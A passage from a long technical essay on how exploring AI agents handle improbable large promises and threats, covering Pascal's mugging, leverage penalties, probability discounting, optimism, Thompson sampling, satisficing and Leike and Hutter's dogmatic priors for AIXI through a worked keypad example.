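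I find no good answer to this in the exchange, and it matters because at an honest probability of 10^−15 the mugger can again sway the agent by promising a large enough payoff. Doubt about the penalty has the same effect. If an agent sees one chance in a trillion that Hanson's reasoning is mistaken, the mugger's story keeps at least a trillionth of the probability it had without the penalty.

### Deciding for every copy

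Mennen also describes a case without random selection. There are N copies of you, where N is 3^^^3, and all of them will make the same choice in the same situation. A being who runs the world as a simulation will approach one copy in disguise, and will kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay five dollars. If you are choosing a policy for all the copies, your chance of being the one approached doesn't matter, because one of you certainly will be. The factor of 1/N therefore disappears, and paying saves almost N lives.

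Readers replied that one should also consider a more probable world that has N copies and no such being, where ordinary swindlers approach one copy in ten billion. In that world, a policy of paying loses five dollars N/10^10 times. This loss also grows with N, and because the world with only swindlers is much more probable, refusing is the better policy.

Mennen accepted the point but added further hypotheses. There might be N² copies, N of whom meet genuine simulators who each control N others, and adding this possibility makes paying better. There might equally be N² copies and only swindlers, which favours refusing. As more such hypotheses are added, the verdict keeps alternating, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

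Hanson's argument therefore needs a further assumption that keeps the expected number of people finite or limits how much they count. Dividing a fixed amount of reality among the inhabitants of each universe would do this, but each life would then count for less in a more crowded universe. The argument would then rely on a bound on total value as well as a penalty in the prior.

### The case for dogmatism

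Some people defend the penalty without Hanson's argument. They propose adopting a prior that makes effects less probable in proportion to their size and gives infinite effects zero probability. Philosophers call this *dogmatism*. It is different from the dogmatic prior, which makes an agent expect disaster if it ever departs from a fixed policy.

Defenders of a prior that penalises large promises see it as the least bad option. Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Someone with such a prior can accept recklessness in principle, because the prior keeps the most extreme gambles from arising in practice. The prior still allows reasonable long shots. In a close election, for example, a voter has roughly a one in N chance of deciding the result for N people, and can have good evidence for that figure.

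The obvious objection is that the dogmatist disbelieves the mugger because believing him would be inconvenient, when people should decide what is likely before deciding what to do. The dogmatist replies that everyone already does something similar with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable at the start, the next toss is still 50–50. To learn anything from the run of heads, you have to assume beforehand that simple patterns are likelier, and you can't justify that assumption from past experience without arguing in a circle.

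The comparison between dogmatism and Occam's razor is partly fair. But many other assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness alone can't tell us which one to adopt, as one defender of dogmatism conceded. Dogmatism also matters most in cases that nobody will ever check, unlike Occam's razor, which leads to predictions that people can check every day.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base a similar prior on experience, so that someone whose past actions have had modest effects should expect modest effects from the next one. This is sensible advice for choosing charities, but it is less convincing when someone claims to be a sorcerer from another dimension, because a record of ordinary decisions has little bearing on that claim.

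Christiano has a different worry, which is that unbounded preferences conflict with one another in thought experiments, and the conflict remains even if the situations are improbable. Similarly, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A is inconsistent even if B will never happen.

### A prize for the agent alone

Hanson's argument depends on there being other people, so it doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers extra happy days to Pascal himself, or a keypad that rewards whoever presses the buttons.

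The philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom that Pascal should find the mugger less credible as the promise grows. A 2010 forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so the number of days he promises is little evidence of whether he has magic. A complexity prior likewise barely penalises a larger prize from the keypad, because a program that releases a googol units is hardly any longer than one that releases 1,000.

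Commenters found other gaps in Hanson's argument. Michael Vassar pointed out in 2007 that a mugger could threaten 3^^^^^3 pigs on a factory farm. Nobody supposes that you might have been one of the pigs, so Hanson's counting doesn't obviously apply. Another commenter imagined a madman who makes you immortal and ties you up in a spaceship for 3^^^3 years, so you are the only victim.

*Pascal's Muggle* extends the argument from people to *causal nodes*, the points in a network of causes and effects. This may cover the pigs and the spaceship. A life of 3^^^3 years contains so many moments that a randomly chosen one is almost never the moment that decides all the rest. But a reward is only a number, and an environment can give a googol units in a single step with no more people, moments or nodes than it needs to give ten. Since none of these counts has to grow with the reward, a designer who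 wants the penalty has to impose it directly.

### The penalised keypad

Let M be the most the agent could gain by leaving its job if a given hypothesis were true. The designer gives that hypothesis a prior probability of at most a/M, where each hypothesis has its own a and these values add up to a fixed number A. The complexity prior can supply the values, with shorter programs getting larger ones.

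Take the four-button keypad with 1,048,576 equally likely codes, where each test costs ten units of wages. Let A be 10, and suppose all of it goes to the idea that exactly one code pays M. The probability that the keypad works is then 10/M, which is 0.01 for a prize of 1,000 and one in 100 million for a prize of a billion. Each code has an expected payoff of

$$M \times \frac{10}{M} \times \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.00001,$$

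whatever the value of M. This is a million times too little to justify a test. With the fixed probability of 0.01 used earlier, a large enough prize would have started a full search.

The penalty also restores a best choice in the earlier example, where code n had a probability of 0.01/2^n and a payoff of 4^n. Dividing each probability by the payoff reduces the expected payoff to 0.01/2^n, so the first code now has the highest expected payoff, although it is still too low to make the code worth pressing.

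The limit on the agent's expected loss returns as well, because the possible gains under long-shot hypotheses, weighted by their new probabilities, add up to at most A. If ε is again the total probability of the long-shot hypotheses, the agent's expected loss in the ordinary environment is at most

$$\frac{A}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 10.1 units, about the loss from a single test. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* similarly concludes that the losses from repeated muggings are finite and depend on the constant the agent starts with, which shrinks every time a mugger fails to deliver.

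A penalty that grows more slowly than M isn't enough. If the probability that the keypad works were 10/√M, the agent would start testing codes once the prize passed about 1.1 trillion.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability shouldn't fall faster than 1/M either, because a mugger could then split one large promise into many small, believable ones. It claims that making the probability exactly proportional to 1/M prevents this, but splitting still works. Under a prior of A/M, every separate offer is worth A, however little it promises. If A is one dollar, the agent refuses to pay 20 dollars for one deal but will pay the same total for 2,000 deals at a penny each, unless it learns from the first few failures. For an explorer, the penalty has to apply to the total reward a hypothesis promises. Otherwise a code that gives one unit of reward a billion times escapes it.

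Even then, the penalty reduces probabilities without making them zero, so an agent with a baseline reward of zero will still work through the codes.

### When the prize is real

Suppose one keypad in a hundred really hides a prize of a trillion units. Searching is then worth about 10 billion units on average, but the penalised agent doesn't search, because it puts the chance of a prize at one in 100 billion.

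Evidence can correct the mistake. To justify testing a particular code, the agent needs 20 bits of evidence, meaning an observation about a million times likelier if that code works than if it doesn't. This is enough whether the prize is a thousand or a trillion. A slip of paper with the code written on it might be sufficient, since a slip with random presses would show that code only once in 1,048,576 times. Each further bit doubles what the agent is willing to give up to run the test.

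A mugger can offer evidence of his powers unprompted, for instance by opening the sky, but a keypad does nothing until somebody enters the right code. Without other evidence, such as a slip of paper with the code on it, an agent whose prior penalises large promises may underestimate the prize forever.

The penalty can also distort predictions about things the agent has already found. Suppose a code has yielded 1,000 units on each of a million attempts. The simplest explanation is that it always will, but without discounting, that hypothesis implies an unlimited total, so the penalty gives it zero probability. If the probability of collecting at least M units in total falls as 1/M, the agent gives the code only an even chance of lasting another million attempts. The Muggle has the same problem with the dark-energy equations, on a larger scale.

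Hanson's version at least depends on facts about the population, whereas a direct penalty depends on what the agent wants. If only one of two agents values coins, they will disagree about whether the keypad is likely to release a trillion coins, even if they have seen exactly the same things.

Dividing a hypothesis's probability by M affects the agent's choices in the same way as dividing everything at stake under that hypothesis by M, so it reduces the weight of ordinary losses as well as the prize. Suppose that in every hypothesis where some code yields a reward of a trillion units, a wrong code loses 1,000. The penalised prior makes the agent give that loss a trillion times less weight too, so if the agent had some other reason to press the buttons, it would almost ignore the danger.

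## Can a different rule for choosing actions resist such promises?

Bounded utility and leverage penalties both change the numbers that go into an expected-utility calculation. An agent could instead keep its utilities and probabilities but use them differently. Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, and AI researchers have several rules for choosing actions without averaging over all the hypotheses. The four-button keypad is a good test of these rules. It has 1,048,576 equally likely codes, trying each one costs ten units of wages, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to exactly one code releasing a prize.

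### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St Petersburg problem, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very improbable cases as if they had zero probability. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. Under this rule, an agent sets every probability below some threshold to zero and then maximises expected utility as usual. Monton defends the rule by arguing that the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably leave an expected-utility maximiser needlessly "poor and on death's door".

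Proposed thresholds differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, slightly less than the chance of fifty tails in a row. Buffon would therefore value the St Petersburg game at about 13 dollars and Monton at about 50. In Bostrom's story, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so either threshold would let him refuse the offer.

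On the keypad, suppose the agent ignores any probability below one in a million. Each code has a probability of 9.5 in a billion, so no prize is large enough to justify testing a single one. But the probability that some code yields the prize is 0.01, ten thousand times the threshold. An agent that evaluates the whole search as one plan can't ignore that, and for a prize of 1.1 billion it will spend up to four months pressing buttons. A plan has to include at least 105 codes for its chance of success to exceed one in a million.

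An agent that recalculates as it goes would also abandon a search that it had nearly finished. Once 103 codes are left, the probability that one of them works is below the threshold, although each is slightly more likely to work than the first code was.

Any repeated risk raises the same difficulty. Someone who ignores a daily risk of one in 10,000 for thirty years has about two chances in three of suffering the harm. Monton and Nicholas Smith, who also defends discounting, answer objections of this kind by saying that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is sensible advice about daily risks, but applying it to the keypad brings back the four-month search, because the million tests are relevantly similar.

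Grouping outcomes by how good they are doesn't settle the matter either. If the agent finds the prize on its thousandth attempt, it has lost 10,000 units of wages, and on its two-thousandth, 20,000. Each success therefore has a different total utility, so the agent considers each one separately. Each has a probability of only 9.5 in a billion, so the agent ignores them all and goes back to work. If the machine refunded the lost wages along with the prize, a refund of less than one per cent of the prize, all the successes would be equally good. Their combined probability would be 0.01, and the agent would search instead.

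Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that is clearly worth entering even though each outcome's probability is below the threshold for consideration. An agent that ignores all these outcomes has nothing left to evaluate. It could instead ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but Pruss points out that it would still have to decide whether to start with the worst outcomes, the best, or some in the middle.

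An agent with a complexity prior starts in much the same position. At Monton's threshold, it ignores every hypothesis whose shortest program is longer than about 51 bits. This excludes the payoff based on the 56-bit busy beaver machine, but it probably also excludes every realistic account of the agent's world, including the true one.

### When a better option looks worse

The philosopher Petra Kosonen has found problems with many versions of the rule. In one of her examples, the threshold is 3 per cent and a machine picks a random number from 1 to 100. Option A pays 10 dollars for numbers 1 to 50, 100 dollars for 51, and nothing for the rest. Option B is identical except that number 50 pays 100 dollars instead of 10, so B can't turn out worse than A. Suppose the agent ignores the improbable 100-dollar prize in each option and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.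 It then values A at 5.05 dollars and B at 5, because it counts the 10 dollars that A pays for number 50 but ignores the 100 dollars that B pays for it.

A more careful version, *tail discounting*, avoids this result. The agent ranks a plan's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a slice at each end whose probability equals the threshold. But on the keypad, a slice of one in a million removes only the hundred or so luckiest searches, where the right code turns up almost immediately. Nearly all of the 0.01 probability remains, so the agent still searches.

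Tail discounting can also fail to stop a mugger. If Pascal already thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, a vast number of happy days is no longer in the tail that he ignores. He then counts even a tiny increase in the probability of getting them, so the mugger can exploit him as before.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore either leads to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or makes the agent's preferences circular, even if the probability threshold varies with the context.

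An example of Kosonen's shows how a circle can arise. The threshold is now 2 per cent, and the agent compares two options at a time. It groups numbers that give the same pair of payoffs and ignores any group with a probability below the threshold. Option A pays 1,000 dollars for numbers 1 and 2, which have a 1 per cent chance each, and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays 10 dollars. Option C pays 1,000 dollars for number 1 and one dollar otherwise. A beats B because the 2 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars just counts and is worth 20 dollars on average. B beats C because the agent ignores number 1 and compares 10 dollars with one. C beats A because the agent now considers numbers 1 and 2 separately and ignores both. Both options pay 1,000 dollars for number 1, but only A does for number 2. For all other numbers, C pays one dollar and A pays nothing.

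A threshold can also make an agent plan an action that it will later refuse to take, which is a problem for explorers because they must plan ahead. Suppose an agent that ignores outcomes with a probability below 2 per cent will get a dollar with probability 0.98. Otherwise, it must choose between nothing and a coin flip that either gains a dollar or loses a million. When faced with that choice, it will refuse the flip, since a 50 per cent chance of losing a million is far above the threshold. But beforehand the loss has a probability of only 1 per cent, so the agent ignores it and prefers to flip the coin. It will pay up to about a cent to prevent itself from refusing later.

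Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) adds that ignoring a possibility affects every choice that depends on it. For example, the agent won't bet on that possibility, however good the odds. In the keypad example, it would refuse to pay a thousandth of a unit for a ticket that pays a billion units if a particular code works, although the ticket is worth 9.5 units on average.

One advantage of discounting over a leverage penalty is that it changes the agent's decisions but not its beliefs. If the agent finds a slip of paper with a code on it, and such a slip is a million times more likely to exist if the code works than if it doesn't, the probability that the code works rises to about 0.01. That is well above the threshold, so the agent tests the code for any prize above about a thousand units. Under a leverage penalty, the same evidence would barely justify a test.

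*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on charitable priorities, moves the rounding into the agent's beliefs. It argues that rounding down is sometimes reasonable because evidence is often too coarse to tell a very small probability from zero. This argument works for the mugger's promise, since nobody can say whether its probability is one in a quadrillion or one in a quintillion. It helps less with the keypad, where the small probability comes from dividing 0.01 by a known number of codes, so evidence that supports 0.01 also supports 9.5 in a billion.

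### Believing the best until proved wrong

Optimism uses probabilities only to rule hypotheses out, if it uses them at all. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience hasn't refuted, whereas a pessimistic agent focuses on the worst. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an optimistic agent with a finite list of possible environments, one of which is the true one. In the simplest version, where nothing is random, the agent finds the environment on the list that allows the highest total discounted reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent crosses off every environment the observation rules out and picks the most favourable one left.

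This agent always ends up acting optimally. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from a finite list, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives exactly the reward that its chosen hypothesis predicts. The true environment is still on the list, because no observation can contradict it, and the agent chose the hypothesis with the highest achievable value. Its reward is therefore at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment. It can't be higher, so the agent is acting optimally, even if its hypothesis is false in some respect that the agent never observes.

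On the keypad, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the job gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the keypad is dead, the agent can collect a discounted total of 50. If a particular code works, it can spend ten steps entering the code and then collect 90.4. The total is therefore higher under every code hypothesis than under the dead keypad, and the agent tries all 1,048,576 codes before it starts the job. It would do the same if the probability that the keypad works were 10^−100. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same job and discount factor would test a single code only if the probability that the code works were at least about 0.106.

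Sunehag and Hutter also limit how long the agent can do badly. If there are m environments on the list and g is the discount factor, the agent's prospects are more than δ below the best achievable for at most

$$m \times \frac{\ln\bigl(\delta(1-g)\bigr)}{g-1}$$

steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ equal to one unit out of 100, this is about 460 steps per environment. For the keypad, it comes to 483 million steps, or about 15 years at one press per second. The search really takes four months, because refuting a code needs only ten steps.

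The limit is proportional to the length of the list, so adding hypotheses adds waste. Eleven-press codes would add about four million environments, and codes that work only on the second attempt would add another million. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, an optimist doesn't divide a hypothesis's probability among its variants, so every variant is a new reason to explore. If the list is infinite, there may be no last contradiction, and the argument fails.

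Randomness makes the search much longer. The data may never clearly contradict a random environment, so the agent rejects it once the history is much less probable under it than under the best-fitting environment. Sunehag and Hutter's theorem requires the agent to wait until the ratio of these two probabilities is below about 9.5 in a billion if it is to be 99 per cent sure of keeping the true environment on a list as long as the keypad's. Suppose the right code unlocks the reward only one time in a thousand, and the agent is patient enough to find that worthwhile. It then has to enter each code about 18,500 times before giving up on it, and trying them all takes about 6,000 years.

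### Counting votes

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant compared three decision rules using a simplified agent that cares only about its next reward. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and each hypothesis predicts the average reward from every action.

The first rule is ordinary expected-reward maximisation, in which the agent takes the action with the highest average predicted reward, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. Under *plurality voting*, the agent adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which each action is best, then takes the action with the largest total. Under *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the probabilities and takes the action that is best under it. Its chance of taking an action therefore equals the combined probability of the hypotheses under which that action is best.

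Garrabrant showed that Thompson sampling also maximises something, namely a product instead of a sum. The agent chooses how often to take each action. For each hypothesis, take the chance that the agent picks the action that is best under it, raise this chance to the power of the hypothesis's probability, and multiply the results together. If the agent gives 0.99 to a dead keypad and 0.01 to one particular code, and works a fraction x of the time, the product is

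$$x^{0.99}\,(1-x)^{0.01}.$$

This is largest when x is 0.99. If the agent never tried the code, the product would be zero.

Each ten-step episode on the keypad can be treated as one decision between working and testing a code. Under expected-reward maximisation, a prize above about 1.05 billion outweighs the wages. Under plurality voting, each hypothesis votes only for its best action, so work gets 0.99 of the vote and each code gets 9.5 billionths. A mugger gains nothing by raising the prize from a billion to a googol, because entering the code was already the best action under that hypothesis.

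The rule treats modest differences in payoff the same way as large ones. A hypothesis that promises 11 units for a ten-step code counts as much as an equally probable one that promises a billion. An equally probable hypothesis that the agent's usual action will kill it also counts the same. An agent following the rule would take an action that it believes has a 51 per cent chance of earning an extra penny and a 49 per cent chance of being fatal.

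Plurality voting also depends on how the agent groups its hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 that some code works. If each code is a separate hypothesis, the codes split the vote and the option to work wins with 0.4. If the agent treats "one of the codes works, at random" as a single hypothesis, testing is the best action under it for any prize above about 10.5 million, and wins with 0.6. Garrabrant accepts that the right grouping depends on context. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), which rebuilds these ideas step by step, also found many open questions in them.

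### The feared wolves

Garrabrant illustrates what plurality voting fails to learn with a hypothesis that is almost entirely true, but falsely predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose the action earns 1, the alternative earns 0.5, and being eaten counts as −100. An agent that maximises expected reward will avoid the action if it gives the wolves a probability above about half a per cent. Under plurality voting, the agent will avoid it only if the wolf hypothesis has more than half the vote. In both cases, an agent that avoids the action never finds out that there are no wolves, because the false hypothesis predicts everything else correctly.

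A common remedy is to take a random action now and then. If the agent does so at a fixed rate, it learns the truth but goes on making random mistakes forever. If it does so with decreasing probability, such as 1/t on day t, a more specific fear can persist. Suppose the agent fears that the wolves come only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which might be the days that matter most. The probabilities of a random action on those days add up to just 1, so the agent has at least a 29 per cent chance of never testing the fear on any of them.

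Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that there are wolves still draws the hypothesis that there are none one time in ten, so it takes the feared action after about ten days on average. It then learns that the action is safe, or gets eaten if the wolves are real. If the wolves are supposed to come only on certain days, the agent tests the action on those days, because on all other days the hypotheses agree about what to do and it has no reason to experiment.

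Thompson sampling acts on every hypothesis in proportion to that hypothesis's probability, even when the danger or payoff it predicts is groundless. This leads it to learn about the wolves, but also to try keypad codes.

### One episode in a hundred

At first, a Thompson-sampling agent at the keypad draws the dead-keypad hypothesis in 99 episodes out of 100 and works for its wages. In the remaining episode it tests a code, so it loses about one per cent of its wages. As codes fail, the probability that the keypad works falls very slowly, and so does the rate of testing. At one press per second, the rate takes about 23 years to fall to one episode in 200. Trying every code takes about 475 years on average, including about 33 years for the last one.

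The size of the prize doesn't affect the Thompson-sampling agent's behaviour, as long as the prize is larger than the ten units of wages. If the prize is 1,000 units, a Bayes-optimal agent never touches the keypad, but the Thompson-sampling agent, if it lives long enough, gives up 10.5 million units of wages for an average gain of 10. If the prize is a trillion units, a Bayes-optimal agent searches immediately, while the Thompson-sampling agent still spends 99 per cent of its time at work.

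The low rate of waste also depends on there being only one keypad. Suppose there are a hundred, each with an independent one per cent chance of working. The agent draws a complete account of the world, which has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one working keypad. It therefore spends nearly two thirds of its time testing codes, even if the prizes are far too small to justify it.

In general environments, the agent has to act on each hypothesis for a while. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent that draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it could hardly ever test a code that works only after six entries in a row, because it would usually switch to another hypothesis before the second entry. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically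 Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the average value of this policy approaches the best achievable. To show that its regret per step becomes negligible, they also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

An example from Guez and colleagues shows how much commitment matters. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, but it doesn't know which end. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders at random. With each end 100 steps away, it takes 10,000 steps on average to reach one, while a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end in 100.

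Thompson sampling can still explore inefficiently despite its commitment. If the agent starts one step from the left end of a very long corridor, the sensible plan is to check that end first. But Thompson sampling heads for the far end half the time, because both ends are equally likely to hold the reward. With discounting, its expected reward is about half that of the Bayes-optimal plan.

### Too much optimism

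Guez and colleagues also compared Thompson sampling with approximate Bayes-optimal planning in larger tasks. In one of these, the mushroom task, Thompson sampling did worse than the planner while using the same statistical model. Five or fifteen free labelled examples improved its results greatly, but it still did worse than the planner with the same examples. An optimistic method that scores each action by a high estimate of its reward also did poorly, although such methods can work well over long periods on large datasets.

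The researchers suspected that Thompson sampling was too optimistic, so they designed a second task to investigate. The agent goes through a series of small problems, each with three options and some clues about them. An option is worth 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, all equally likely at first, so trying one at random loses 0.8 on average. The agent can try options or skip to the next problem. What it learns from one problem helps with later problems of the same type, and the researchers varied the number of types.

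An agent facing only a few types benefits from taking some early losses to learn, but with many types it learns little that it can use again, and the best policy is to skip nearly everything. The Bayesian planner made gains when what it learned applied to later problems. When it didn't, the planner skipped more problems and ended up near zero. Thompson sampling kept trying options and did poorly, especially when there were many types.

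The arithmetic explains why. If the agent knows nothing about the current problem, it imagines one value for each option, and each value has a two in five chance of being positive. The chance that at least one of the three is positive is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{5}\right)^3 = 0.784.$$

So nearly four times in five, the agent imagines a profitable option and chooses it, even though the average option loses money and the agent will learn almost nothing useful from trying it. It makes the same mistake with the hundred keypads.

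The size of a possible loss doesn't affect how often Thompson sampling takes the risk either. In another of their examples, accepting brings either a reward of 1 or a large loss, and refusing brings nothing. Suppose the loss is a million and has a probability of 0.99. Thompson sampling still accepts one time in a hundred, for an average loss of about 9,900 per decision. A related method draws several hypotheses and acts on the most favourable one. With ten draws, it accepts nearly one time in ten.

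### Settling for good enough

A reader of Garrabrant's gave an example of a different kind of perfectionism. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10 units, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Passing is sensible, but it isn't the best action under any hypothesis about the combination, so a Thompson-sampling agent never passes. Almost every guess earns it 8 units less than passing would, and a correct guess earns only 1 unit more.

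Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed *satisficing* Thompson sampling for cases like this. The agent looks for an action that is good enough rather than the best one, which usually takes less information. In one of their examples, there are endless slot machines, with payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling keeps moving to a new machine because there is always a better one somewhere. A satisficing agent that accepts anything within 0.05 of the maximum needs to try about 20 machines on average if one play reveals a machine's payout. In the suitcase example, a tolerance of one unit is enough for the agent to pass every time.

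Dilip Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent decide what is worth learning. It weighs how many bits of information each possible target requires against how far the resulting actions would fall short of the best. The designer sets how much weight the shortfall gets relative to the information. If the weight is small, the agent settles for an action it can choose without learning anything, and if it is large, the agent behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling.

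The agent needs only about 0.28 bits of information to always know the best action on the keypad, because that action is almost certainly "work". But each test yields about a quarter of a millionth of a bit, so the agent needs about a million tests. An agent that compared the possible gain with only the number of bits would greatly underestimate how many steps it needs, so it has to account for the number of steps per bit.

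The tolerance also determines whether satisficing protects the agent from improbable promises. If an action has to be good enough under whichever hypothesis the agent draws, a job that pays 0.9 out of 1 passes with a tolerance of 0.1, and the agent leaves the keypad alone. A job that pays 0.5 fails, so the agent tests codes as often as before. If the tolerance applies to the average shortfall instead, improbable hypotheses count for less. The job that pays 0.5 falls short by 0.5 with a probability of 0.01, or by 0.005 on average, so a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the agent at work. But the average shortfall grows with the promised prize. If rewards have no cap, a large enough promise pushes the shortfall above any fixed tolerance, and the agent goes back to the keypad.

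## What happens when an agent explores too little, or tries everything?

Improbable hypotheses can predict harm as well as large payoffs. As with the feared wolves, a false prediction of harm is harder to get rid of than a false prediction of a payoff, because an agent that avoids the actions it believes are harmful never finds out that the prediction is false.

Threats and promises enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a ten-press code brings a reward of 1 forever with probability p, a reward of 0 forever with probability q, and otherwise does nothing. With a baseline reward of r and a discount factor of g, testing the code is worthwhile only if

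$$p\,(1-r) - q\,r \;>\; r\,(g^{-10}-1).$$

If q is zero, this is the earlier threshold for a single test. Each percentage point of threat cancels one percentage point of promise at a baseline of 0.5, and nine at a baseline of 0.9, because there the agent has nine times as much to lose as to gain.

### The dogmatic prior

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that fear of this kind can hold AIXI to almost any routine, even though no reward exceeds 1. Take any routine that a program can carry out, such as "go to work and never touch the keypad". Let ξ be the usual weighted mixture of all computable environments. Now add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent keeps to the routine. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior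 is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Rescaled, they are 1/(1 + ε) for hell and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary mixture. With ε = 0.05, that makes 0.952 and 0.048. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ counts as a universal prior.

An agent that always obeys never sees evidence against hell. Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν only if ν and ξ assign different probabilities to what the agent observes, and they do so only after the agent departs from the routine. After a million days at work, the agent still gives hell a probability of 0.952, though it can learn everything else about its job in the normal way. In a later version of the proof, Leike gives each environment a twin that differs only in punishing disobedience. The agent can then work out which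 pair of twins its world belongs to, but not which of the two it is in.

On a scale where a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1, departing from the routine brings 0 with probability 0.952 and at most 1 with probability 0.048. Departing therefore has a value of at most 0.048, and in general at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε. If the agent expects the routine to be worth more than 0.05, following it is the only optimal choice. A job with a reward of 0.06 per step would keep the agent from trying the keypad even if the ordinary mixture made it nearly certain that the first button led to a reward of 1 forever.

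The agent may leave the routine once it expects less than 0.05 from it. A reader in an online discussion of the theorem doubted that punishment would always make such an agent leave. If ε is small enough, an occasional stray reward, caused by something like a cosmic ray, would keep the agent following the routine.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half. In another, AIXI chooses among slot machines, and a dogmatic prior can make it stay forever with any machine that pays something.

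### Which complexity prior?

The remedies from earlier sections don't address this problem. Utility is already bounded, and discounting small probabilities doesn't help because hell is the agent's most probable hypothesis under this prior. Hell would be improbable under a more ordinary prior, so the question is how far from ordinary a prior has to be before the agent gets stuck.

The altered prior doesn't have to be very far from the original. With ε = 0.05, each ordinary hypothesis keeps at least one fortieth of its former weight, a reduction about as large as if its program became five bits longer. This would hardly affect an agent that only makes predictions. The number of mistakes it makes about a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so changing the programming language adds only a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter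 showed that no such guarantee can exist for AIXI, because the initial beliefs of an agent that acts can lead it never to collect the evidence that would correct them.

This also affects attempts to measure intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI's optimality as the basis of the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a complexity prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the score, but with a suitable dogmatic prior it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest. There is also a prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

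Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explained the theorem using two environments, Heaven and Hell. With ε = 0.05 again, both pay 0.05 whenever the agent outputs 0. Outputting 1 pays 1 in Heaven, but in Hell the first 1 ends all reward. If the programming language makes Hell more than 20 times as probable as Heaven, AIXI outputs 0 forever and never learns which environment it is in. Armstrong concluded that "use a complexity prior" is sufficient advice for an observer but not for an agent, because the choice of complexity prior matters for an agent.

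One reader proposed a training period in which an operator overrides the agent and forces it to try things until the Hell hypothesis has lost its weight. Another replied that an operator can't force every test. The prior might strongly favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no sensible training would refute that. Several people suspected that an ordinary programming language, not chosen to cause trouble, would avoid the problem, but nobody had a proof. The physicist Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify a natural choice by giving universal machines more weight the more easily other machines could imitate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. One can require the language to be easy to translate to and from a reference language, but somebody still has to choose the reference language.

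### When every action looks the same

Leike and Hutter also constructed an *indifference prior*, which gives an agent with a fixed lifetime no reason to prefer any action to any other. Suppose the agent has two buttons and 100 steps to live. Every program in the prior starts with a string of 100 bits, with all strings equally probable, and at each step the next bit determines whether the environment swaps the two buttons before responding. Whichever button the agent presses, the environment is equally likely to receive either one. Even if the agent works out some of the past swaps, it can't use them to predict the next one.

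Every policy is then Bayes-optimal, so only the agent's tie-breaking rule determines whether it spends its life at work or at the keypad. The construction is more contrived than the dogmatic prior because it allows no program of 100 bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent lives longer but the language stays the same.

### Good enough

AIXI can act suboptimally even with a reasonable prior. Hutter had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally, at least on average, in every computable environment. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over those environments does so. He called the reason the "good enough effect".

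The proof, as Leike presents it, begins with an environment in which the agent's job gives a reward of 1/2 per step and a side path gives none. The path gets longer over time. An agent that enters it at step t stays on it until only 1/t of the total weight of its future is left, so its value on entering is at most 1/t.

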